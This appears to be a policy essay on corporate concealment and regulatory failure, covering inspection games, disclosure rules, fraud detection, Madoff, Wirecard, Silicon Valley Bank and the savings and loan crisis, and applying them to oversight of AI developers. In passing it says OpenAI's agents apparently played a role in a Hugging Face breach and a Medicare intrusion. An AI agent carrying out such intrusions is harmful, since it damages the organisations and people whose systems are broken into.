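| Company complies | Company 0, regulator −5 | Company 0, regulator 0 |

Neither the company nor the regulator can settle on a fixed choice. If the company always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting, and the company would then start violating the rules. If it always violated them, the regulator would always inspect, and the company would then comply. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other side's two options equally good.

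The company gains 20 by violating and pays 100 if it is inspected, so it is indifferent between violating and complying when the probability of inspection is 20%. An inspection costs the regulator 5 and saves it 50 if the company is violating, so the regulator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the probability of violation is 10%.

If the fine doubles to 200, the regulator can inspect half as often, at a rate of 10%, and still keep the company indifferent. The violation rate stays at 10%, because it depends only on what inspections cost and what they save. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to one AI system auditing another, calls this the "paradox of penalties".

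According to the same paper, laboratory experiments confirm that heavier punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. The paradox also depends on the regulator being free to inspect less. If a statute fixed the inspection rate at 25%, the company in the example would face an expected penalty of 25 for a gain of 20, so it would comply. The rate would have to be binding, because a regulator free to choose would then be tempted to skip the inspections.

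If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they examine, the regulator has to inspect 40% of the time to keep the company indifferent between complying and violating, and the violation rate doubles to 20%. Hiring people who can understand an AI developer's evidence might therefore reduce violations when a higher fine would not.

A regulator may also check AI developers less carefully because journalists are already investigating them. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), simulated regulators underinvest in checking developers when journalists investigate them well. This saves money as long as the journalists can see what matters, but they have little chance of seeing a model that is used only inside the company.

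### When it pays not to know

A duty to report problems can discourage a company from looking for them. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) compared firms that must disclose what they know about a product's dangers with firms that may stay silent. If firms knew the same amount under either rule, mandatory disclosure would be better because consumers could use the information. But firms gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves, which can make voluntary disclosure better for society overall.

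Teaching notes from the Kellogg School of Management show that requiring a company to disclose test results can discourage it from testing. Suppose, for illustration, that a product is equally likely to be safe and worth 100 or unsafe and worth nothing, and that a test costs 5. If the company must disclose the result, an untested product sells for 50. A tested one sells for either 100 or nothing, which also averages 50, so the company would pay 5 for no benefit. Now suppose the company can hide a bad result, and buyers pay 30 for a product when the seller discloses no result. Testing then brings in 65 on average, compared with 30 without it, so the company tests, but the public learns only of good results.

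Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, they find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent because information about the risk no longer matters to consumers. That equivalence is less reassuring for a catastrophe that would cost more than everything the developer owns.

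The firms in the Kellogg example test only to impress buyers. An AI developer also wants to find faults it can fix, so a duty to disclose would not end all testing. But there is evidence that companies avoid recording dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites common legal advice not to put dangers in writing, because a court may later read the document. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence.

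A duty to test removes part of the problem. The company can no longer choose not to know, and outsiders who know it has results can infer more from its silence, as in the example where the cut-off fell from 41 to 24. But unless the law specifies the test, the company still decides how hard to look, and no law can specify a test for a danger nobody has thought of.

### The incentives of AI developers

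*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models what an AI vendor does when it controls much of the evidence about its own product. The vendor chooses how much to spend on reducing harm and how open to make its system to checking. Its business customers require a minimum level of openness, and the vendor provides only that minimum, because more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. Customers then decide how closely to monitor the product. They monitor less when changing vendors is expensive, because they can do little with what they find.

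In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When customers are locked in and nobody has independent audit rights, the vendor's efforts reduce it only to 37%. Making it easier to switch supplier reduces it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights reduces it to zero. These numbers are illustrative, so only their order means much. Incident reporting also helps in the model, because it gives the regulator evidence that the vendor can't suppress by making its system harder to check. But a real developer responsible for reporting its own incidents can withhold some of that evidence by not reporting them.

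An internal model has no customers, so nobody outside the company sets a minimum or monitors the product. In Burnat and Davidson's formula, the chance of harm stays at the full 60% if both of these are set to zero and there are no audit rights or other sources of pressure. A real developer would still have its own reasons for caution, including the safety of its staff and systems.

Other recent models of AI oversight leave out much of the problem of hidden evidence. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes a conflict between an auditor and an AI company that must remove certain data from a model, but assumes the auditor already knows the relevant facts about the model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates competing AI providers and their incidents, but leaves out whistleblowers and regulators who discover hidden failures.

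A leading developer is likely to gain a lot by hiding a problem. Suppose reporting a fault would delay a product by ten days, and the product brings in $10 million a day. If those sales would be lost for good, the company saves $100 million by staying silent. With a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million for silence to lose money on average. With a 2% chance, it would have to exceed $5 billion. A fine fixed in dollars also deters a company less as it grows, because the gain from avoiding a delay grows with its sales.

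Legal uncertainty lowers the expected penalty for silence further. LawAI, for example, considers it far from clear whether the Hugging Face breach triggered any existing duty to report. If a company thinks there is only a 50% chance that the law covers its incident, the chance of detection is 20%, and the fine is 100, then its expected penalty for silence is 10. The reduced fine for reporting must then fall to 10 as well. The expected penalty is also low for a near miss, because there is no victim to complain and detection is therefore unlikely. Yet an early report of a near miss may be more useful than a prompt report of a disaster.

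A company that discloses a problem can lose more to competitors than it would pay in a fine. Vendors interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of AI companies that sell to governments, described competitive risk as an obstacle to revealing more about their systems. Rivals can use technical details to catch up and an admitted failure to win customers. Secrecy can also make it harder for competing companies to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advancing towards a danger threshold find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

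A company that reports its own problem may gain some credit with customers, staff and officials, which would offset part of the harm from disclosure. But outsiders can reward this openness properly only if they know how hard each company looked for problems. Otherwise they may give a developer credit for reporting few incidents when it never reads its logs.

It is also harder to judge how much credit a company deserves for reporting a problem that was about to emerge anyway, as may have been the case when OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role. When detection is almost certain, the company will lose reputation whether or not it reports, so any reduction in the penalty makes reporting worthwhile. The Medicare intrusion is a better test because the Australian agency had noticed nothing when OpenAI reported it. Even then, the chance of exposure was probably not zero, since anyone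 inside OpenAI who knew what had happened might have told someone.

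## Who discovers misconduct that a company hides?

Whether a penalty deters a company depends on how likely the company is to be caught, and nobody has measured that likelihood for AI developers. Economists have estimated it for corporate fraud, where shareholder lawsuits leave a record of what companies hid and how it came out. In most of those cases, someone other than the securities regulator or the company's auditor exposed the fraud.

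### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The study began with 2,171 shareholder class actions, since law firms almost automatically sue a large company when bad news lowers its share price. It excluded small and foreign companies, dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and a few other groups, leaving 216 cases. The companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have involved negligence or honest mistakes.

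For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. The press sometimes called someone else the whistleblower. For example, the researchers credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, although Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reasons to hide their part, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company had risen abnormally in the three months before the fraud came out.

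In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table lists the main groups that exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
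| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the resulting fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to almost a quarter and the SEC's fell to 6%.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" attributes the pattern partly to how much easier it is for some people to get information. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while SEC officials have to search for it among thousands of companies. Financial incentives also matter. In healthcare, where federal law often pays informants a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

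Auditors see inside a company, but they have a reason to keep quiet. Half of those that exposed a client's fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal. New auditing standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, although the scandal itself must also have made them more careful.

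The study probably undercounts employees, because a journalist who received a secret tip from one would get the credit. It also covers only frauds that became public, so it can't show who stops frauds early or how many go undiscovered.

### Estimating the fraud that nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate misconduct stays hidden. Andersen had audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed US companies. After Enron's fall, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look hard for old problems. Journalists and short sellers were also searching for other companies like Enron. The paper compares these clients with companies that had never come under the same suspicion, counting only misconduct that began before December 2001 and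 came to light by the end of 2003.

The share of companies caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of being caught. If both groups committed fraud equally often, dividing one group's share by the other's removes the unknown rate of fraud:

(share of other companies caught) / (share of former Andersen clients caught) = (normal chance of detection) / (chance of detection under heavy scrutiny)

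If heavy scrutiny exposes every fraud, the last term is 1 and the ratio equals the normal chance of detection. The paper's totals imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) corrected their published accounts for more than clerical errors, compared with 117 of the other 2,404 companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a ratio of 0.34. The ratio for frauds that auditors exposed is 0.29, and combining the two measures gives a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. About two frauds in three therefore stay hidden in normal times. Dyck and colleagues conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

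Andersen's clients did no worse than the other companies on any of eight measures of actual or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000, once the researchers allowed for size, debt and industry. This supports the assumption that the two groups were equally honest, despite Andersen's reputation. The gap in detected fraud between the groups disappeared in 2004–2006. If the extra scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, fewer frauds should have been found among Andersen's former clients than among the other companies in those years.

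The other assumption, that scrutiny exposed everything, is almost certainly false. If the new auditors missed any fraud, the true chance of detection is even lower than a third. It is also lower if Enron made auditors more vigilant at every company. The true chance could be higher than a third if nervous new auditors demanded corrections that calmer auditors would have let pass. The estimate based on auditors' discoveries also rests on only 21 cases.

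If the chance of detection is one in three, a fine has to exceed three times the gain to deter misconduct. It would be rash to apply that detection rate to AI. The Hugging Face attack, like Andersen's collapse, set off searches of old records, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and no group of them carried on as normal to serve as a comparison.

### Madoff and the check that nobody made

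A tip helps only if the authority recognises its significance. Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, ran a Ponzi scheme, which uses new investors' money to pay existing ones. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed the fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), given to the Senate, reports that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business.

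The most detailed complaint about Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment analyst, who sent versions of it to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last was called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns. A hedge fund manager raised similar doubts in 2003. In 2004, SEC examiners found emails in which staff at another firm had worked out that the options market was too small for the trades Madoff claimed to make. An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million wrote to the SEC in 2005. Another informant wrote in 2006, and again in 2008 to say that Madoff kept two sets of records.

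In 1992 the SEC suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme and learnt that he had placed all his customers' money with Madoff. Officials made sure that the customers were repaid, but never asked whether Madoff had taken the money for this from other clients. When they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the clearing house for US securities, they got them from Madoff rather than from the DTC.

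Two more examinations, in 2004 and 2005, focused on front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders. One team drafted a letter asking the NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, for trading data, but never sent it because it judged that the reply would take too long to review. The other team's assistant director wrote to an institution that Madoff said cleared his trades, and learnt that Madoff's account had shown no activity in the period in question. The assistant director took no further action, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

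Madoff gave SEC investigators his DTC account number when he testified in May 2006. According to Insurance Journal (2009), he thought it was "game over" and was astonished when nobody followed up. The investigators did ask the NASD whether he held any options on a particular date, but they dropped the matter even after the NASD replied that he held none.

Kotz later made the check himself, as he describes in the Senate Banking Committee's hearing transcript, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). He compared Madoff's customer statements with DTC records for the day of the testimony and immediately saw that Madoff was trading far less than he claimed. The examiners had feared that they would receive too much data to review, but Madoff traded so little that there would have been few records to read.

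The failed examinations also helped Madoff, who told hesitant investors that the SEC had already looked at his firm. Meanwhile, several private firms, which had no power to demand anything from him, studied the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

Kotz found no evidence that bribes, personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the SEC's work. The SEC's staff never accepted that there was a fraud, so their failure differs from that of supervisors who understand a problem but delay acting on it.

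### Wirecard and the complaint against journalists

BaFin, Germany's federal financial regulator, acted against some of the people who raised concerns about Wirecard, a German payments company. The *Financial Times* began to question Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In January 2019 it reported, from internal documents, that staff in Singapore were suspected of using forged contracts to inflate revenue. On 18 February BaFin banned investors from opening new short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months, citing a threat to market confidence. In April it filed a criminal complaint over suspected market manipulation that named short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in 2020.

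In response to the allegations, BaFin did ask the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a small private body that reviewed company accounts, to examine Wirecard's. FREP had not finished when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later. BaFin directly supervised only Wirecard's banking subsidiary because it classed the parent as a technology company.

In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because it could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion supposedly held at two Philippine banks. Both banks said the account documents were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June. As with Madoff, a third party held the decisive record. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about cash that Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had relied instead on documents from a trustee and Wirecard.

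The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, reviewed the German authorities' work in November 2020. It found that BaFin and FREP had different ideas of who was responsible when accounts showed signs of fraud, and that confidentiality rules kept them from sharing information. It also criticised FREP's lack of scepticism and warned of a heightened risk of the finance ministry influencing BaFin.

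### Why officials don't recognise a warning

Officials in both cases judged the warning partly by who sent it. SEC investigators discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider and had mentioned a reward. One wrote in an email, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009), that Markopolos was "on a fishing expedition" and knew less about Madoff's operations than the SEC did. Yet Markopolos could have claimed a reward only if Madoff was front-running, and he had called that explanation unlikely. The short sellers who attacked Wirecard did stand to gain, but they would have lost money if they were wrong.

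AI regulators will also be tempted to dismiss warnings about a developer. A warning may come from a competitor, a campaigner or an employee who left on bad terms, and a busy official can dismiss it much faster than check it. Kotz was considering a modest remedy in which someone who knows the subject would have to review a tip before the agency drops it, and staff would record who made the decision and why.

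The SEC's examiners lacked relevant expertise, which made it harder to judge the tips on their merits. The agency sent specialists in stockbroking to examine an investment manager, and they looked for front-running because they understood it. When junior examiners wanted to continue, their superiors told them that time was up or that a question was outside the scope. Evidence about AI is probably harder to judge, because even the developer may misread it, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

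Dividing the work between offices also hindered the SEC. Its Boston office understood Markopolos's complaint and wanted an investigation, but sent the case to New York because Madoff was there, then followed up twice. Kotz observed that Boston would probably have uncovered the fraud if it had broken with good practice and kept the case. The 2004 and 2005 examinations ran at the same time in different offices, and one team learnt about the other from Madoff. Oversight of AI is also split between states, countries and agencies, and news of the Medicare intrusion was slow to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute.

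Regulators gave Madoff the benefit of the doubt because of his prestige. He sat with junior examiners for hours, dropped names and told them he was on the short list to be the next SEC chairman. Wirecard belonged to Germany's main share index and was a rare national success in technology. The leading AI companies have similar standing. Governments also depend on them for technical advice, and officials may find it hard to suspect the people who taught them the subject.

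### When there is no outside record

AI oversight normally relies on evidence from the company being examined, which was the SEC's worst mistake. Financial regulators can avoid this by checking a trade with the other party or a deposit with the bank. But when an AI developer reports that a safeguard blocked 99% of dangerous requests, there may be no outside record to check. Even METR's evaluators worked from Anthropic's own data.

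Hugging Face's logs are one exception, since they served the purpose that the clearing house's records could have served for the SEC. Suppliers of computing power may also have records, but these show how much computing a developer used and reveal little about how its models behaved. If a test stayed inside the company, the closest an authority can come to calling the clearing house is to repeat the test itself.

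An inadequate AI safeguard may be harder to establish than a financial fraud like Madoff's. He either had the options he claimed to hold or he did not, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. A financial fraud also tends to end when investors ask for their money and it isn't there, while an overstated safeguard can go unnoticed until someone defeats it.

Several groups that expose financial fraud would see little of an AI developer's safety problems. Analysts and short sellers study accounts, which don't record how a model behaved in testing. Short sellers also need shares to bet against, and a safety failure may not lower the share price. Industry regulators found 13% of the frauds, partly because they could already demand information for other purposes, but few officials have such routine access to AI developers. Journalists have done better, as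 Google's case showed, but they need a source inside the company to learn about a model used only internally.

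## Why do supervisors who see a problem delay acting or keep it quiet?

The SEC never recognised Madoff's fraud, but bank supervisors have often found a weakness, described it in a letter to the bank's managers and then waited while it got worse. This delay is called forbearance. Some supervisors have also helped to hide a weakness from the public or from other authorities, which is called supervisory concealment. Better information does little to make an authority act if it already knows about a problem and has reasons to wait.

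### How officials examine a bank

US bank supervisors work inside the companies they oversee. Tarullo (2026) explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that rules alone are not enough because nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an environmental agency can measure a chimney's emissions. The rules therefore cover things that officials can measure, above all capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank can obey such a rule and still defeat its purpose. For example, an early international standard required no capital against credit lines of up to a year, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year.

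Bank examiners look for problems by reading loan files, testing risk models and questioning managers. They usually sum up their view in an annual rating. The main system, CAMELS, grades a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, grades the parent companies of large banks separately, on a scale from "Broadly Meets Expectations" down to "Deficient-2". A low rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and require it to seek approval for new directors.

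Examiners also issue findings that the bank must correct, called "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". If findings are not enough, supervisors can escalate to an informal written agreement and then to formal orders, fines and the removal of executives.

Almost all bank supervision is secret. Outsiders don't see a bank's rating or its open findings, and the bank isn't allowed to publish them. They usually learn how supervisors behaved only after a costly failure, when the law requires the agency's inspector general to investigate. Tarullo, who was a Federal Reserve governor until 2017, cautions that this record consists entirely of failures. It leaves out the banks that supervisors quietly saved, because outsiders can't count them.

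### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It quadrupled in size within a few years and held more than $200 billion in assets. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of the deposited money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the blog beSpacific.

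Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, along with many letters that would normally have stayed secret. In the cover letter, Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, blames SVB's managers first but concedes that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". An agency has reasons to be selective when it reviews itself, but the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), by its inspector general, also found that officials had identified weaknesses without lowering the bank's overall rating until August 2022.

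When SVB closed, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, 12 of them urgent. The oldest dated from June 2019, and supervisors had opened 12 of the 31 in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Thirteen findings concerned computer systems, data and security, and six concerned liquidity, SVB's ability to pay customers who wanted their money back. Only one, from November 2022, concerned interest rates, and it was not urgent.

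| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Weak credit controls, and managers who reacted to problems instead of anticipating them | Rated management "satisfactory" |
| November 2021 | Basic faults in SVB's preparations for a cash shortage | Issued six findings and postponed the annual rating |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
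| August 2022 | A cash shortfall in SVB's own 30-day stress test | Downgraded governance, but judged the cash position adequate |
| November 2022 | A model that predicted rising income while income fell | Issued one ordinary finding and planned a downgrade |
| December 2022 | Bond losses that would hit earnings if withdrawals forced a sale | Sent a memo to senior officials |

The stress test shows how supervisors can discount a serious warning. From July 2022 SVB had to hold enough cash and saleable assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals under stress. By the end of August it was about $18 billion short. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, both supervisors and managers called this an "operational" shortfall, because SVB owned plenty of bonds but lacked good arrangements for turning them into cash. In October the managers changed the test's assumptions,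 which cut the amount SVB needed by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to assess it in the next annual liquidity review, which they had not finished when the bank failed.

SVB's governance rating came even later. A new and more experienced team took over in 2021 and by November was considering "Deficient-1", but after discussions with officials in Washington it decided that it needed more evidence. The rating came in a letter dated 17 August 2022 (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2023), 288 days after the six liquidity findings. The letter attributes the delay partly to a wish to "better assess the thematic root causes" of earlier findings. A "Deficient-1" rating normally leads to at least an informal enforcement agreement, but officials at several agencies were still drafting one when SVB failed 205 days after the letter.

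### Why the staff did not escalate

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that expectations changed after 2018, and that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising one, although no written policy required this. In 2021 staff warned SVB that an enforcement agreement about its technology was coming, but then dropped the agreement because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

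Supervisors were also reluctant to contradict their colleagues, who had rated SVB satisfactory in May 2021, less than seven months before the new team would have had to do so. They viewed the bank more favourably because it was making good profits and none of its weaknesses had yet caused a loss. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, an apparent breach of the rules, but supervisors decided not to cite the bank because it was looking for one.

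No one further up corrected the delay either. Officials in Washington took part in decisions about SVB and also graded the San Francisco staff on their supervision. In 2022 they rated the San Francisco programme for large banks "Strong". The reviewers worried that this double role might lead local staff to defer to the people who graded them.

However, supervisors failed at SVB partly because they did not understand some of its risks. They put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023, and the review found that they never fully appreciated the danger of so many uninsured deposits from one industry. Their forbearance was clearest on governance and liquidity. A forceful order on those problems at the end of 2021 might also have limited SVB's losses on bonds, since the bank only started removing its protection against rising interest rates in March 2022.

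People disagree about what supervisors should have been doing instead. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a representative of the large banks argued that examinations had come to resemble management consulting and needed to return to core financial risks. The list of findings partly supports him. But poor governance was a core risk at SVB, where there is no evidence that managers told the full board that a measure of interest-rate risk had exceeded its limit for years.

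### When the rules hide the loss

SVB's reported capital stayed well above the legal minimum because accounting rules let it ignore price falls on bonds it intended to keep. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity. Tarullo notes that this figure would have been about minus $3 billion at market prices, although the calculation leaves out the value of the bank's cheap deposits. The rule wasn't written to protect SVB, but in the early 1980s US officials loosened the accounting rules for a whole industry because so many of its firms were failing.

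Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took short-term deposits and used them to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated S&Ls and ran their deposit insurance fund, lowered their minimum capital from 5% of deposits to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982. It let S&Ls that sold mortgages at a loss spread the loss over many years instead of recording it at once. Weak S&Ls could also give the insurance fund certificates in exchange for promissory notes and count the certificates as capital.

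The accounting treatment of mergers went furthest. Suppose a failed S&L owed depositors 100 and had assets worth 80. A healthy S&L that took it over could record the missing 20 as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. The shortfall then disappeared from the accounts, although the merged company had no more money than the two had separately.

*History of the Eighties* (1997), a study by the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, counted 415 savings and loans (S&Ls), with $220 billion in assets, that were insolvent at the end of 1982 if goodwill and similar items were excluded. The S&L insurance fund did not have enough money to close them all. The new accounting rules were public, so an expert could have reversed the adjustments. But the official figures made an insolvent industry look merely weak to most depositors and politicians, so the rules amounted to supervisory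 concealment on a very large scale.

Waiting to close an insolvent company is expensive because its owners have nothing left to lose. Suppose a savings and loan owes insured depositors 100 and has assets worth 95. If officials close it now, the insurance fund loses 5. If they wait, the owners can make a risky investment that has a 30% chance of raising the assets to 110 and a 70% chance of cutting them to 75. The investment loses 9.5 on average, but the owners still gain from trying it because they keep 10 if it succeeds and would get nothing if the company closed now. The fund's expected loss rises from 5 to 17.5. Economists call this kind of bet "gambling for resurrection".

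A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The FDIC economists Curry and Shibut (2000) calculated that the crisis cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. Delay does not explain the whole difference, because property markets also collapsed in Texas and elsewhere, and some S&L owners committed fraud. But closing the insolvent S&Ls in 1983 would have stopped them from lending into the Texas boom.

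### What a supervisor gains by waiting

The economist Edward Kane attributed the S&L delays to officials' incentives. Closing an institution makes the people who supervised it look incompetent, so they prefer to keep it open until they have moved on, perhaps to a better-paid job. *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (Boot and Thakor, 1993) models this concern with reputation formally. In the model, outsiders can't see how well a regulator monitors banks, so they judge the regulator partly by whether it has to close a bank. A regulator that cares about its reputation therefore closes banks later than the public interest requires.

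Announcing a bank failure can badly damage a supervisor's reputation. Suppose the public thinks a supervisor is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A bank fails 5% of the time under a competent supervisor and 20% of the time under an incompetent one. If the supervisor announces a failure, the public should raise its estimate of the chance that the supervisor is incompetent from 50% to 80%. If no failure comes to light, the estimate should fall to 46%. The supervisor can put off the worse judgement by keeping a failure quiet, which makes secrecy as attractive as delay.

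Tarullo thinks Kane's account overstates some motives, and he doubts that officials go easy on banks to get jobs there, since a bank might prefer to hire a rigorous analyst. He puts more weight on who can complain. A bank that finds its examiners too harsh can go to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. If the examiners are too lenient, nobody outside can tell, whereas neighbours of a polluted river at least know that something is wrong. The damage from lenient supervision may not appear until years later.

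Political pressure adds to the imbalance while the economy is growing. In January 2006, US agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. Within a few years, more than 500 banks had failed, many after heavy losses on such loans.

### Measuring leniency

US law created a natural experiment for testing these explanations. Since the 1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. The bank's condition does not determine whose turn it is. If each bank had only one supervisor, a bad rating might reflect either a tough examiner or a bad bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used the rotation to compare the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same bank.

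Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of the downgrades the next time they examined the bank. In the 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues report that the gap was widest for the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also admitted to more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, an earlier version of the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010 and mostly left out those already in serious trouble.

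States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to fail later. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings because the rotation does not assign banks to states at random. The published abstract therefore claims only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that the supervisors wanted to protect lending in their own state. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. The researchers found no support for the claim that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Their 2012 draft had named industry capture as a partial cause, so their explanation of the gap changed more than their finding that it exists.

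In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Brown and Dinç studied how governments in 21 emerging economies delayed action on failing banks during the 1990s. They found that about a quarter of the large private banks failed within seven years, and that governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its licence just before an election than after one. The pattern held after they allowed for the state of the economy and of each bank. A lack of information can't easily explain this, because officials are unlikely to learn more about banks right after an election.

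Their second study, *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), found that governments were also less likely to close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. The effect was stronger when the government had a large budget deficit. Officials can manage one failure, but if half the industry has the same problem, those who start closing banks must either find money for all the failures or explain why they are treating one bank more harshly than the others.

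### The case for waiting, and the attempt to forbid it

Some delay is sensible. A bank may be short of cash but otherwise sound, and closing it would destroy a business that could have recovered. Falling interest rates after 1982 did help some savings and loan associations. Publicizing a bank's weakness can also cause it to fail, because depositors who see others withdrawing their money have good reason to withdraw theirs. Silicon Valley Bank's own announcement started a run, and the panic spread to First Republic, another large bank, which might otherwise have survived.

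Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, argue that privately sparing a failing bank can be best for the public. In their model, if one bank fails, depositors may lose confidence in the supervisor that licensed it, and therefore in every other bank it licensed. The panic can spread even if the banks have lent each other nothing. Openness raises confidence beforehand but makes it harder to stop a panic once one has begun. However, a supervisor would behave the same way whether it was protecting the public or its own reputation, and secrecy prevents anyone from finding out which.

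Congress responded to the savings and loan crisis by removing some of supervisors' discretion. Under the "prompt corrective action" rules of 1991, regulators sort banks into five categories by capital. As a bank drops to lower categories, its supervisor must impose tighter restrictions, such as limits on growth and a required plan to rebuild capital. If tangible equity drops to 2% of assets, the supervisor generally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or justify another course in writing. Officials acting under such a rule no longer have to prove that action is necessary, but they do have to justify delay.

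The weakness of prompt corrective action is that it depends on a fall in reported capital, which usually comes late, after the bank has recognised its losses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2011 that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis. At SVB the rules were not triggered in time, because the bank's reported capital was healthy until its last week.

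Since SVB failed, US policy has moved towards relying on such financial measures, not away from it. Tarullo describes the changes up to mid-2026:

- In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervisory staff by 30% became public, and two other agencies proposed to define "unsafe or unsound" practices mainly by material financial harm.
- In November 2025 the Federal Reserve revised its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" with a deficient grade for governance, provided its capital and liquidity grades are satisfactory.
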